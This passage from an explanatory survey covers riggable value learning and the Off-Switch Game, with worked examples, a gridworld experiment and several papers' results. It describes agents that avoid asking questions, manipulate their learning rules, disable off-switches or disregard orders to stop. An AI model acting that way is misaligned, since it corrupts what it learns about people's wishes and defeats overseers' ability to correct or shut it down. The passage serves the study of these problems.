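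Repairing the three errors changes the scores as follows:

| What the agent does wrong | Asking | Silence | Asking, after repair | Silence, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges future choices by present values | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Foresees "cake" but does not change its values | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Foresees "the right value is the hard one" but does not change its values | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

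Correcting the first error raises the score for asking, because the agent had undervalued what it would do with the answer. Correcting the other two lowers the score for staying silent, and asking then has no value because the agent already acts on the information it would receive.

A learner with none of the errors therefore asks only when an answer might improve its decisions. Armstrong notes that designers may want more than this, especially early on, and could give the agent a preference for learning its values. That preference would bias its choices about when to ask. For instance, if the agent expected someone to contradict what other people had told it, it might avoid that person so that it wouldn't "unlearn" some of its values.

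Armstrong also suspected that the conditional form was too strong, and a simple case shows that it is. If $f$ is the fact that three people die, the condition fails for the repaired agent from the first version, although nothing is wrong with that agent. If the agent asks, it kills only after hearing "death", so three deaths make $R_{\text{death}}$ certain. If it stays silent, it kills in any case, so three deaths leave $R_{\text{death}}$ at one half. The condition therefore has to exclude facts that the agent's own choices bring about, and Armstrong did say that he might need to restrict the range of facts. If $f$ is instead a full description of the environment, the condition makes the probability of each reward function depend on the environment and not on the action, as the rule $\eta$ does in an uninfluenceable process.

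He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for values and facts and normalise them until the equations held, but he could not tell whether this would work in general. The rest of the paper describes a different design, which makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values.

### Would a coherent Bayesian make these errors?

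Several readers thought the last two versions described a badly built learner and showed nothing about value learning in general. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), another of Armstrong's posts, made this objection. If an agent believes that an action is bad whenever people say it is, and that people would probably say so, it should conclude that the action is probably bad. The commenter argued that almost any practical system would make this inference and asked why anyone would remove it. An agent that makes the inference has already taken the answer it expects into account, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

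Part of the disagreement is about the word "world". In the comments on *Cake, or death!*, a reader asked why an agent that foresees "cake" does not conclude that it lives in the world where the programmer says "cake". The answer was that an agent that doesn't ask lives in a third world, where the programmer says nothing. The reader had taken a world to fix what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow, and said that the problem seems to go away under this definition. In the 2020 paper's terms, the reader's worlds are environments, while Armstrong's are complete histories. An environment includes what the programmer would say if asked, even if the agent never asks.

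Christiano pressed the objection hardest, in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior." He argued that even a bad model of people would not produce it. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that whatever people say about their preferences is true. If the agent thinks people's words always reflect fixed preferences, it must also think it cannot change those words, so it has no reason to try. If it knows it can change them, it will not take the changed words as evidence. He thought the problem could arise only if designers directly specified how the agent updates on its observations, without modeling how preferences lead people to speak, or if they used a model in which the agent's actions cause the preferences. He didn't expect anyone to do either.

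Jessica Taylor, another commenter, gave a numerical example in which an AI thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 points if they like it and −5 if they don't. The AI believes that they will report their preference correctly 80 percent of the time, with or without the drug. Giving heroin has an expected score of −1, and the AI would learn just as much by withholding it, so it doesn't give them the drug.

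Suppose the AI also has a second model, which correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. The AI uses this model to predict the person's answer and the first model to interpret it. In the first model, the predicted "yes" raises the chance that the person really likes heroin from 40 to about 73 percent, so giving heroin now seems to be worth about 2.3 points. The AI's predictions contradict its inferences about values, and the contradiction raises the score it expects. Similarly, the cake-or-death agent in the second version has predicted the programmer's answer but has not updated its values to reflect that prediction. Taylor said she knew of nobody who advocated such a design.

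Armstrong denied that he meant this. He replied that an AI assuming people always choose rationally could use a single set of accurate predictions and conclude that people like heroin whenever some minor event happens. The event would happen only if the AI forced the drug on them. This is a serious problem but a different one, because the AI would act on its bad hypothesis about what people want without needing to avoid any evidence.

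He answers the charge of incoherence in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, where he writes that "both groups are right". The post describes a child who wants to steal a cookie and strongly suspects that any parent would forbid it. The child assigns a value of 0 to leaving the cookie alone, 1 to stealing it when nobody has said no, and −1 to stealing it after a parent has said no. The child's best plan is then to steal the cookie without asking. This plan breaks no rule of probability or expected utility, so the child is a coherent Bayesian.

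According to Armstrong, the child violates the idea of learning values. A rule that stealing cookies is wrong only if the child asks about it is coherent, as is a rule that stealing them is wrong only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars, but neither is what people mean by a value. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to facts that do not depend on the agent's decisions. Nobody can plan to change their expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy had last year, but a powerful enough agent could change its estimate for next year by building some. Probability theory does not determine whether values depend on the agent's decisions, so the designers have to choose.

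Some commenters doubted that the cookie example shows this. Parents usually punish a child less for taking a cookie without asking than for taking it after a refusal, and many people think defying an explicit order is wrong in itself. A child with ordinary moral beliefs could therefore have good reason not to ask. Armstrong agreed that the example was imperfect. The formal point doesn't depend on it, since the simulated agent that walked past both parents faced no punishment for asking.

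Christiano and Taylor are right about any agent that treats people's preferences as fixed and their words as evidence of those preferences. Good's theorem covers such an agent, and its designer does not have to add a conservation condition by hand. But coherence alone does not produce such an agent, as Armstrong says. The learning process $\rho$ in the 2020 paper specifies directly which reward function follows from which history, which is the first of Christiano's two routes. The agent that maximises the resulting score is coherent but still avoids asking questions.

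It is less clear whether anyone would build such a learner. One participant in the 2014 discussion expected designers to start by tying an AI's values to something easy to specify, such as an input field that the programmers control, because nobody could yet define the preferences behind it. The AI could affect what goes into the field. Armstrong raised a similar problem with a rule that an action is bad only if a person says so, since an AI could avoid that judgement by killing everyone. A better rule would refer to what people would have said freely, but someone would have to define "freely". His critic thought that a model in which preferences cause statements would solve this, because it would recognise that a statement made under pressure is weak evidence of preferences. Another commenter replied that recognising pressure requires a sophisticated model of a person's mind.

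By 2016 the two sides nearly agreed on the practical question. Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult, and Armstrong said he had not seen a decent Bayesian proposal. A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* (2017) traced the manipulation to an agent that takes a person's word "as truth, rather than as evidence", and added that nobody knew how to write down the full probabilistic model that would fix it. Armstrong and colleagues later pointed out that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to rule out these errors have to settle a great deal before they switch the agent on.

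## What the agent is scored on if it never asks

Designers have to decide in advance how to score an agent that never asks. The child's even default makes silence worth 5 points whatever the parent thinks, so it is less neutral than it looks. Even when asking carries no penalty, an agent avoids it if the default score is higher than the score it expects after hearing the answer.

### The condition for avoiding a question

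Let $b$ be a list of weights, one for each candidate reward function, that add up to 1. Let $V(b)$ be the best expected score the agent can get if those weights never change:

$$V(b) = \max_\pi \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R b_R\, R(h_n).$$

The weight $b_R$ can mean either the probability that $R$ is right or the share of $R$ in a blend. *Probabilities, weights, sums* points out that both readings lead to the same behaviour if the agent will learn nothing more about its reward. A silent agent will learn nothing more, so $V$ gives the value of silence under either reading.

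Write $b_0$ for the default weights and $b_k$ for the weights after answer $k$. Suppose the answer carries no other news about the world, so that $V$ is the same function before and after it. Silence is then worth $V(b_0)$, and the agent avoids a free question exactly when

$$V(b_0) > \sum_k P(k)\,V(b_k).$$

To see where the difference comes from, let $\bar b = \sum_k P(k)\,b_k$ be the agent's forecast, the average of the weights it expects to have after the answer. The advantage of asking over silence splits into two parts:

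$$\underbrace{\sum_k P(k)\,V(b_k) - V(\bar b)}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{V(\bar b) - V(b_0)}_{\text{rigging}}.$$

The learning part is never negative, because $V$, like the child's curve, is the highest of a set of straight lines and therefore convex. The rigging part compares the forecast with the default and can have either sign. If the default equals the forecast, the rigging part is zero and asking is at least as good as staying silent, which is Good's theorem. If the default is worth more than the forecast, the agent stays silent when the difference exceeds what it would gain by learning.

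*Rigged reward learning* shows both incentives on a graph of $V$ against the probability of one reward function. The incentive to learn is how far the curve lies below the straight line joining its ends, at the agent's current belief. The incentive to rig comes from the shape of the curve, and it disappears only if the curve is a horizontal line.

The learning part rewards an agent for settling its reward function early, even if it learns nothing by doing so. In the same post, a domestic robot expects a person to arrive in an hour and set its switch to tidying or cooking, with equal odds. If the robot sets the switch at random now, it gains an hour of useful work. The rigging part is zero because the odds stay the same, but the person no longer chooses the robot's task.

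### The threshold for the child

With $b$ as the weight on $R_B$, the child's curve is $V(b) = \max(10b,\, 1-b)$. The even default gives $V(\tfrac12) = 5$. Asking gives $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$, where $p$ is the chance of hearing "banker". The child therefore stays silent when $1 + 9p < 5$, that is, when $p < 4/9$.

When $p = 0.3$, asking scores 3.7, and a child that acted on its forecast without asking would score 3, so learning is worth 0.7. But the default scores 5, which is 2 more than acting on the forecast, so the child gives up the 0.7 from learning to keep the extra 2 from the default.

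When $p$ is between 4/9 and 1/2, the default still offers more than the forecast, but the child asks anyway because it values the answer enough. So an agent with a riggable process may still ask. Above 1/2, the child is more eager to ask than it should be. It would give up as many as $9p - 4$ points for an answer, which comes to 5 points at $p = 1$, even though it would learn nothing from the answer.

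How much the child loses by staying silent depends on which reward function is correct. Suppose it is the one the parent would name if asked, even if the child never asks. A silent child becomes a banker and earns $10p$ on average, while a child that asks earns $1 + 9p$. Staying silent therefore loses $1 - p$ points, which is between 5/9 of a point and 1 point over the range in which the child prefers silence. By its own count, the child gains $4 - 9p$ points by staying silent. At $p = 0$, it credits itself with 5 points but earns none, when asking would have earned it 1 point.

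Only part of this loss comes from not having the parent's answer. At $p = 0.05$, under the right reward function, the child earns 0.5 points for choosing banking without asking, 0.95 for choosing medicine without asking, and 1.45 for asking first. A child who goes into banking without asking therefore loses 0.95. It would lose 0.5 of that even if it chose medicine, and it loses the other 0.45 by choosing banking by default. At $p = 0$, the whole loss comes from the choice of career, since the child already knows what the parent would say.

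The threshold also depends on the units of the two reward functions. If banking is worth $M$ points under $R_B$ and medicine is worth a smaller number $m$ under $R_D$, a child with an even default stays silent when

$$p < \frac{M/2 - m}{M - m}.$$

If $M$ is at most twice $m$, this never happens. If $M$ is far larger than $m$, the threshold is close to one half. Multiplying $R_D$ by ten would make the two careers equally rewarding, and the child would always ask. A child that was certain of $R_D$ would behave the same before and after the change, so designers who test each reward function separately would see no difference.

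### Three possible defaults

Designers could replace the even mixture with the forecast, so that $d = p$. They could also use a worst case, the weights that minimize $V$. For the child, $V$ is lowest at $b = 1/11$, where both careers are worth 10/11 of a point. The table gives the child's own expected score in each case.

| Chance of "banker" | Asking | Silence, even mixture | Silence, forecast | Silence, worst case |
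|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.91 |

The even mixture gives the same score in every row because it ignores everything the child knows about the parent. It also gives weight to candidates that the child has ruled out. Suppose the designers add a third reward function that gives 100 points for staying in bed, which no parent would endorse. An even mixture of the three functions makes a day in bed without asking worth about 33 points, while no answer the child might hear is worth more than 10. The child then never asks, whatever it believes about its parents.

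With the forecast as the default, the child never does better by staying silent than by asking, and it is willing to give up exactly as much to ask as the information is worth. This requires the default to change with every clue about the parent. It also requires a single forecast, which may not exist. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", a default that matches the father's answer removes any reason to avoid him, but the child still gains by going to the mother instead. This incentive disappears only if every way of asking or not asking leads to the same forecast, which is what unriggability requires.

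Using the worst case also prevents avoidance, since no answer can take the child below the lowest point on its curve. But it makes the child value answers too highly. A child that is already sure the parent will say "banker" would give up as much as 9.09 points to hear that answer. If it can't reach a parent, it is indifferent between the two careers even when it knows which one the parent favours. An agent that values answers this highly also has a reason to pester or pressure people until they give one.

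### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the even default in a small simulated world, four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A pile of money lies directly north of the start and a stethoscope directly south. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer fixes the agent's reward function. Taking the money is worth 10 points under $R_B$, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 point under $R_D$, and every step subtracts 0.1 points under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

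The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state and improves the estimates by trial and error. There are 36 states because each of the twelve squares can be combined with certainty of $R_B$, certainty of $R_D$ or the even mixture. The agent takes at most ten steps per episode and tries a random action a tenth of the time. Armstrong and colleagues ran the learning 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

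For a second agent, used as a comparison, the right reward function is whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent hears it. The true scores in the table also come from her opinion.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
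| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, with equal odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three steps and would score 0.7, while going straight to the money would score 4.9.

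When the parents are certain to disagree, the agent avoids asking the father and goes to ask the mother. The father is nearer, but his answer would leave the agent with 0.7 points. On a larger grid with the same penalties, the agent would go to the mother for any route of up to 50 steps.

The third set-up has no riggable default, because every choice leads to the same expected reward function. The agent does ask, but only the closer parent. By the mother's standard, it gets the wrong object half the time, and its true score is less than half the score it gives itself.

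These agents have no model of what a parent might say. In the first set-up, the agent explores, gets the answer "doctor" whenever it asks, and ends up with low estimates for the squares where the parents stand. So these agents can "foresee" an answer only in the sense that they have already met it in training.

The experiment confirms the arithmetic in a world where the designers wrote the learning rule by hand, but it doesn't show how often such rules arise elsewhere. It also doesn't test the threshold closely. If both parents always agree, the penalty for each step moves the threshold from 4/9 to 7/15 (about 0.47), and none of the four set-ups has odds just below that value. At even odds the agent prefers asking by only 0.3 points, so a slightly more distant father or a slightly lower chance of "banker" would stop it from asking.

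### Giving up reward with certainty

The trip to the mother scores worse than the direct route under both reward functions. It scores 9.5 compared with 9.9 under $R_B$, and −0.5 compared with −0.1 under $R_D$.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to a second policy if its best outcome is worse than the second policy's worst outcome under every reward function the agent might learn. Armstrong's forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives the smallest possible case. An agent chooses once between $a_0$ and $a_1$. Choosing $a_0$ makes $R_0$ the correct reward function, and choosing $a_1$ makes $R_1$ correct.

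| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | **2** | 3 |
| $R_1$ | 0 | **1** |

In both rows, $a_1$ is better by one point. But the agent can only collect the scores in bold, so it compares 2 with 1 and chooses $a_0$.

Rohin Shah gives a more familiar example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student would do best to start a project today, whatever the deadline is. She could instead spend today getting her teacher to name a later deadline, by asking whether the project is due next week or the week after. If she cares about how well she does against the deadline she ends up with, she may do this even though starting today is better under every possible deadline. In *Reward function learning the value function*, a kitchen robot behaves similarly. It cooks two pizzas and then spends three more turns walking to a lever that makes cooking the right reward. This raises its score from 0.45 to 0.8, although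 stopping after the pizzas scores higher under both of its candidate reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose there are two reward functions, $R_B$ and $R_D$, and policy $X$ is certain to beat policy $Y$ under both. Pick a number $t_B$ that is below every score $X$ can get under $R_B$ and above every score $Y$ can get, and pick $t_D$ in the same way for $R_D$. Because the process is unriggable, the average final weight on $R_B$ is the same number $q$ whichever policy the agent follows. The expected score of $X$ is therefore above $q\,t_B + (1-q)\,t_D$ and that of $Y$ is below it, so the agent won't choose $Y$. If the process is riggable, $q$ can differ between the two policies and the argument no longer holds.

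The words "with certainty" matter because a sensible agent may choose a policy that scores worse on average than another under every reward function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* compares doing nothing, which scores 0 under both of two equally likely reward functions, with finding out which one is right and pursuing it. Pursuing a function scores 1 under that function and −2 under the other. Each function then averages −1/2 over the two cases, so doing nothing has the higher average under both. But an agent that finds out first always scores 1 under the function that turns out to be right, and scores −2 only under the one that turns out to be wrong.

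Not every riggable process leads to such sacrifices. The silent child who becomes a banker makes none, because $R_B$ ranks banking above any alternative that doesn't end in banking. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if the agent would sacrifice reward with certainty under some relabelling of its reward functions. A relabelling keeps the learning process the same and replaces each reward function with another, so that any blend of the old functions becomes the same blend of the new ones.

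Adding 1 point for asking to both of the child's reward functions is enough to turn its silence from a questionable choice into one that is worse than an alternative under both. Asking and then becoming a banker regardless of the answer now beats silent banking by 11 to 10 under $R_B$ and by 1 to 0 under $R_D$. A child that foresees the answer "doctor" still stays silent, because it expects 5 points from silence and only 2 from asking and becoming a doctor. Any bonus below 4 points would fail in the same way. Designers who notice that an agent avoids questions might well try a small bonus like this.

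The general proof is much like the two-action table. It starts from the last point at which a choice between two actions changes the expected reward function. It then uses new reward functions that all rank one action exactly one point above the other, but the worse action leads to the function that gives higher rewards. The resulting scores are those in the table, each lowered by 1.

This theorem doesn't show how likely a sacrifice is with the reward functions that designers actually use. A riggable process may be harmless with one set of functions and wasteful with another, so a good test result with one set doesn't guarantee a good result with others. An unriggable process avoids certain sacrifices with any set.

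### Would anyone build such a learner?

In the 2016 exchange with Armstrong, Paul Christiano said that one would "have to really stretch" to write down a system with these problems. He expected designers to model how a person's fixed values lead them to speak. A designer who does this never has to choose a default, because the model already gives each reward function a probability, whether or not anybody speaks. Before the question is asked, that probability equals the forecast.

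The Arbital page on learning while acting takes a similar view. It gives the example of a delivery robot that is 60 percent sure its user wants a package at home rather than at the office. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the robot will take a worse route to avoid being corrected. The robot makes the first of the three errors, judging its future choices by its present values. The page describes two repairs and concludes that the problem isn't a serious obstacle, though it says the repair based on a full probabilistic model becomes much subtler when the robot can't compute the probabilities exactly.

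Armstrong answered that most proposals for value learning break the assumption of fixed values, and he was fairly sure that methods based on human approval do too. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of "ask your programmer", which people readily call a learning process even though it is very riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues state the reply most generally when they write that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". They don't prove this, but it is plausible because unriggability requires the expected reward function to be exactly the same under every policy. Each modification is an event in the agent's history, and the agent's actions will usually affect whether people make it. If one policy makes people even slightly more likely to change the reward, the expected reward function will differ between policies unless some other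 effect happens to cancel the difference.

This reply shows that some incentive to rig is nearly unavoidable in a system that people can correct, but not that the incentive is large. By the condition above, an agent avoids a question only if the default beats the forecast by more than the answer is worth, and a slightly riggable process may never meet that condition. *Reward function learning the value function* expresses hope for processes that permit a little manipulation in return for a lot of useful learning, and Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether "almost unriggable" processes exist that are also easier to specify. A strictly uninfluenceable process would need exact definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent".

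The problem can also arise without an odd default, as Shah shows in the Alignment Newsletter. He imagines a system that has a prior over reward functions and a fixed rule for updating it, and that is scored at the end using its final beliefs about the reward. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and the rule is to infer that she likes whichever fruit she eats. A robot finds apples easier to grip, so it throws the bananas away, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it even if she preferred bananas. Shah thought in 2020 that this could happen in most reward learning set-ups of the time, given powerful enough optimisers. He attributed it to training the agent's actions but not the update rule, so that the agent learns to manipulate the rule.

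His example also shows how designers can end up with a learner that has one model for predicting people and another for interpreting them, even though, as Jessica Taylor remarked, nobody had proposed one. A robot that learns by trial and error finds out what Alice will do when the bananas are gone, but its rule for interpreting her behaviour stays as the designers wrote it. Likewise, the gridworld agent learned in training what the parents would say, but its learning rule didn't let that knowledge count as an answer.

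## Whether to ask about being shut down

An agent that asks "Should I go on, or stop?" may be told to stop. Good's theorem assumes that every action stays available after the question, but the answer "stop" removes them all. If the person stops the agent only when stopping is better, the agent can still gain by asking. As with the child, though, it may avoid asking if its designers score it generously for staying silent.

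Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue them afterwards. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep machines subservient. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can prevent a human from switching it off, and works out when it would choose to let the human do so.

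### The Off-Switch Game

The robot works for a person and is considering a single action. The action is worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$. The robot doesn't know $U$, but its score is whatever the person gets. Switching off is worth 0. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

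Acting has an expected score of $\mathbb{E}[U]$. If the robot defers to someone who chooses well, that person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so the expected score is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least as high as both the score for acting and the score for stopping.

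Suppose $U$ is +3 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $1.8 - 2 = -0.2$ and stopping is worth 0, so a robot deciding alone would switch itself off. Deferring is worth $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.8$, because the person stops the action when $U$ is −5. The whole gain of 1.8 comes from good actions the robot would otherwise have given up. If the probability of +3 were 0.7, a robot deciding alone would act and expect 0.6. Deferring would be worth 2.1, and the gain of 1.5 would come from the harm the person prevented.

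Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative value. The number $U$ is a fact about the person and is the same whether or not the robot defers. When the person says "stop", the robot misses only an action that would have lost it 5 points. The robot is like the child whose parent's opinion determines the right career whether or not anyone hears it.

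Waiting helps the robot only if the person's answer depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth half of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or −0.1 in the example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A robot that treats the person's answer as random and unrelated to $U$ never gains by leaving the switch alone.

A robot also gains nothing by deferring if it is already sure of $U$. If it knows $U$ is 3, it gets 3 points whether it acts or defers to someone who never makes a mistake. If the person has a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping it, deferring is worth only 2.97 points, so the robot acts without asking. For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean 1, the gain from deferring to someone who never makes a mistake is about 0.76 when the standard deviation is 3 and only 0.08 when it is 1.

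Making the robot as unsure as possible is a poor remedy, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who builds robots for unknown customers, each of whom gives the robot a noisy signal of $U$. Customers did best on average when the robot was exactly as uncertain as Bayes' rule implied. Extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

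The game depends on the value of information, so the exceptions to Good's theorem also apply to it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

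Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers determine the robot's choice, whatever its beliefs about $U$ look like in detail. Let $q$ be the probability that the action is good, $g$ its average value when it is good, and $\ell$ the average loss when it is bad. The other two numbers are error rates: $\epsilon_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability that the person stops a good action, and $\epsilon_{\text{go}}$ is the probability that they allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

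$$q\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{stop}})\,g \;-\; (1-q)\,\epsilon_{\text{go}}\,\ell.$$

(This follows the paper's proof. The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct decision in the second term, where the proof has the probability of an error.)

In the example with a 0.6 chance of +3, deferring to a person who errs at the same rate $\epsilon$ in both directions is worth $1.8 - 3.8\epsilon$. This beats switching off if the person errs less than about 47 percent of the time, so even someone slightly better than a coin toss is worth consulting. A more confident robot defers only to more accurate people. If it thinks the chance of +3 is 0.95, acting is worth 2.6 and deferring is worth $2.85 - 3.1\epsilon$, so it acts without asking anyone who errs more than about 8 percent of the time. That includes a person with a 10 percent error rate, even though deferring to them would be worth 1.42 points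 to the first robot.

These mistakes lower the robot's score only because deferring lets the person decide. Suppose the confident robot could ask the person with the 10 percent error rate for advice and then decide for itself. After hearing "stop", it would still think the action had about a 68 percent chance of being good, so it would carry on and expect 2.6 points overall, the same as if it had not asked. Good's theorem guarantees that advice can't lower the robot's expected score when asking loses no points, but it doesn't cover questions that give someone else control. A designer could therefore build a robot that is always willing to ask but still doesn't stop when told.

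Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person whose errors become rarer as the cost of an error grows. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

$$\sigma^2 D - |\mu|\, C.$$

Here $C$ is the probability that the person overrides what the robot would have done alone, and $D$ is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as the action gets better. The first term is what the robot gains because the overrides depend on how good the action is, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. The robot can therefore gain from asking an erratic person only if it is unsure enough about how good the action is.

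In both models, the person can only allow or stop an action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead treats the person's messages as preferences about an underlying decision, and the robot has to learn from them. It recovers the original results with machine learning models that learn from such preferences. It also allows for people who cannot rank two options, perhaps because they have several aims.

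### A model that leaves out the truth

The robot must also interpret the person correctly. Ryan Carey tested this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an earlier name for assistance games. In the paper, a robot can take a safe course worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. The person knows the risky course's value, and the robot learns about it from the person's instructions.

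One robot in ten has a sign error in its programming. The faulty robot estimates that the risky course is worth either 2 or 54. It prefers the risky course whatever it learns from the person, so the person's instructions have no value to it. The fault and the bad case occur together 5 percent of the time, and each time 50 points are lost, an average loss of 2.5. Since the game never yields more than 2 points, the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does.

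Adding a shutdown button worth 0 points doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot believes carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores the button. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button instead, the person can tell every robot to take the safe course and then switch off any that heads the other way. This earns 1 point from each working robot and nothing from the faulty ones, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and the expected value is negative again.

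Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already given an informal example in which designers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the part of its goal that is wrong.

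An agent might also learn all it can from people and then have no further use for their answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the first example, a free and reliable way of learning $U$ would be worth 1.8 points, the same as deferring, so the switch would add nothing.

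Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about whether such an agent would accept shutdown, between Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the Off-Switch Game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. Yudkowsky argued that an agent with a faulty rule for learning human values would do best to learn everything it could from people and then pursue whatever goal the rule gave it. Since the agent could foresee this, it would resist shutdown from the start. Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the right goal zero probability, and that an agent with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure. He added that if its final goal were only 0.1 percent wrong, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had.

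Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. Its best guess at that point might still be far from what people want. The blog's author thought the disagreement was ultimately about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model, caused by a bug rather than a badly chosen prior. The example does not show how common such errors would be, or whether they would usually be as harmful.

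### Questions that cost something or come again

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax two more assumptions. The first is that answering questions takes none of the person's time or attention. If each question takes $c$ points' worth, a robot asks only when it gains more than $c$ by asking. If $c$ is 0.5, the unsure robot still asks because it gains 1.8, but the confident robot acts alone because it gains only 0.25, even from a person who never errs. Freedman and Gleave think this is often what people would want, since a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. The robot that acts alone may still obey an order to stop, but nobody gets the chance to give one before it acts.

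The second assumption is that the game lasts for one round. Suppose it lasts for 100, and in each round the robot can choose action A, worth −1, or action B, worth +1, but doesn't know these values. It proposes A in the first round, and the person tells it to shut off. If the game had only one round, the robot would obey, because the person's response shows that A is not worth doing. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, skip this turn and propose B in the next, which could earn it 99 points.

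The robot has taken "shut off" to reject only A, because the person had no other way to reject A. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the person says "shut off" when they could have said "wait", the robot learns that it has nothing better to offer and no longer has a reason to stay on. This assumes that the person chooses correctly between the two. Longer plans are harder to judge, so people will probably make more mistakes about them, and a robot that expects mistakes has more reason to disregard an order to stop. One workaround is to ask only about small steps, but longer tasks then require more questions, which increases the total burden of asking.

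Other agents can also put an agent at a disadvantage if it waits, for example when a rival is likely to act first without consulting anyone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, studies whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer when they interact.

### When both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot may act without asking the person, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

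In their file-deletion game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and the assistant has code that is compatible with only one of them. Only the user knows the version and only the assistant knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
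|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A user with version 1.0 doesn't know whether the code would earn 3 points or lose 5, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 faces −1 or +5 and agrees. The average payoff is

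$$\frac{0 + 0 - 1 + 5}{4} = 1.$$

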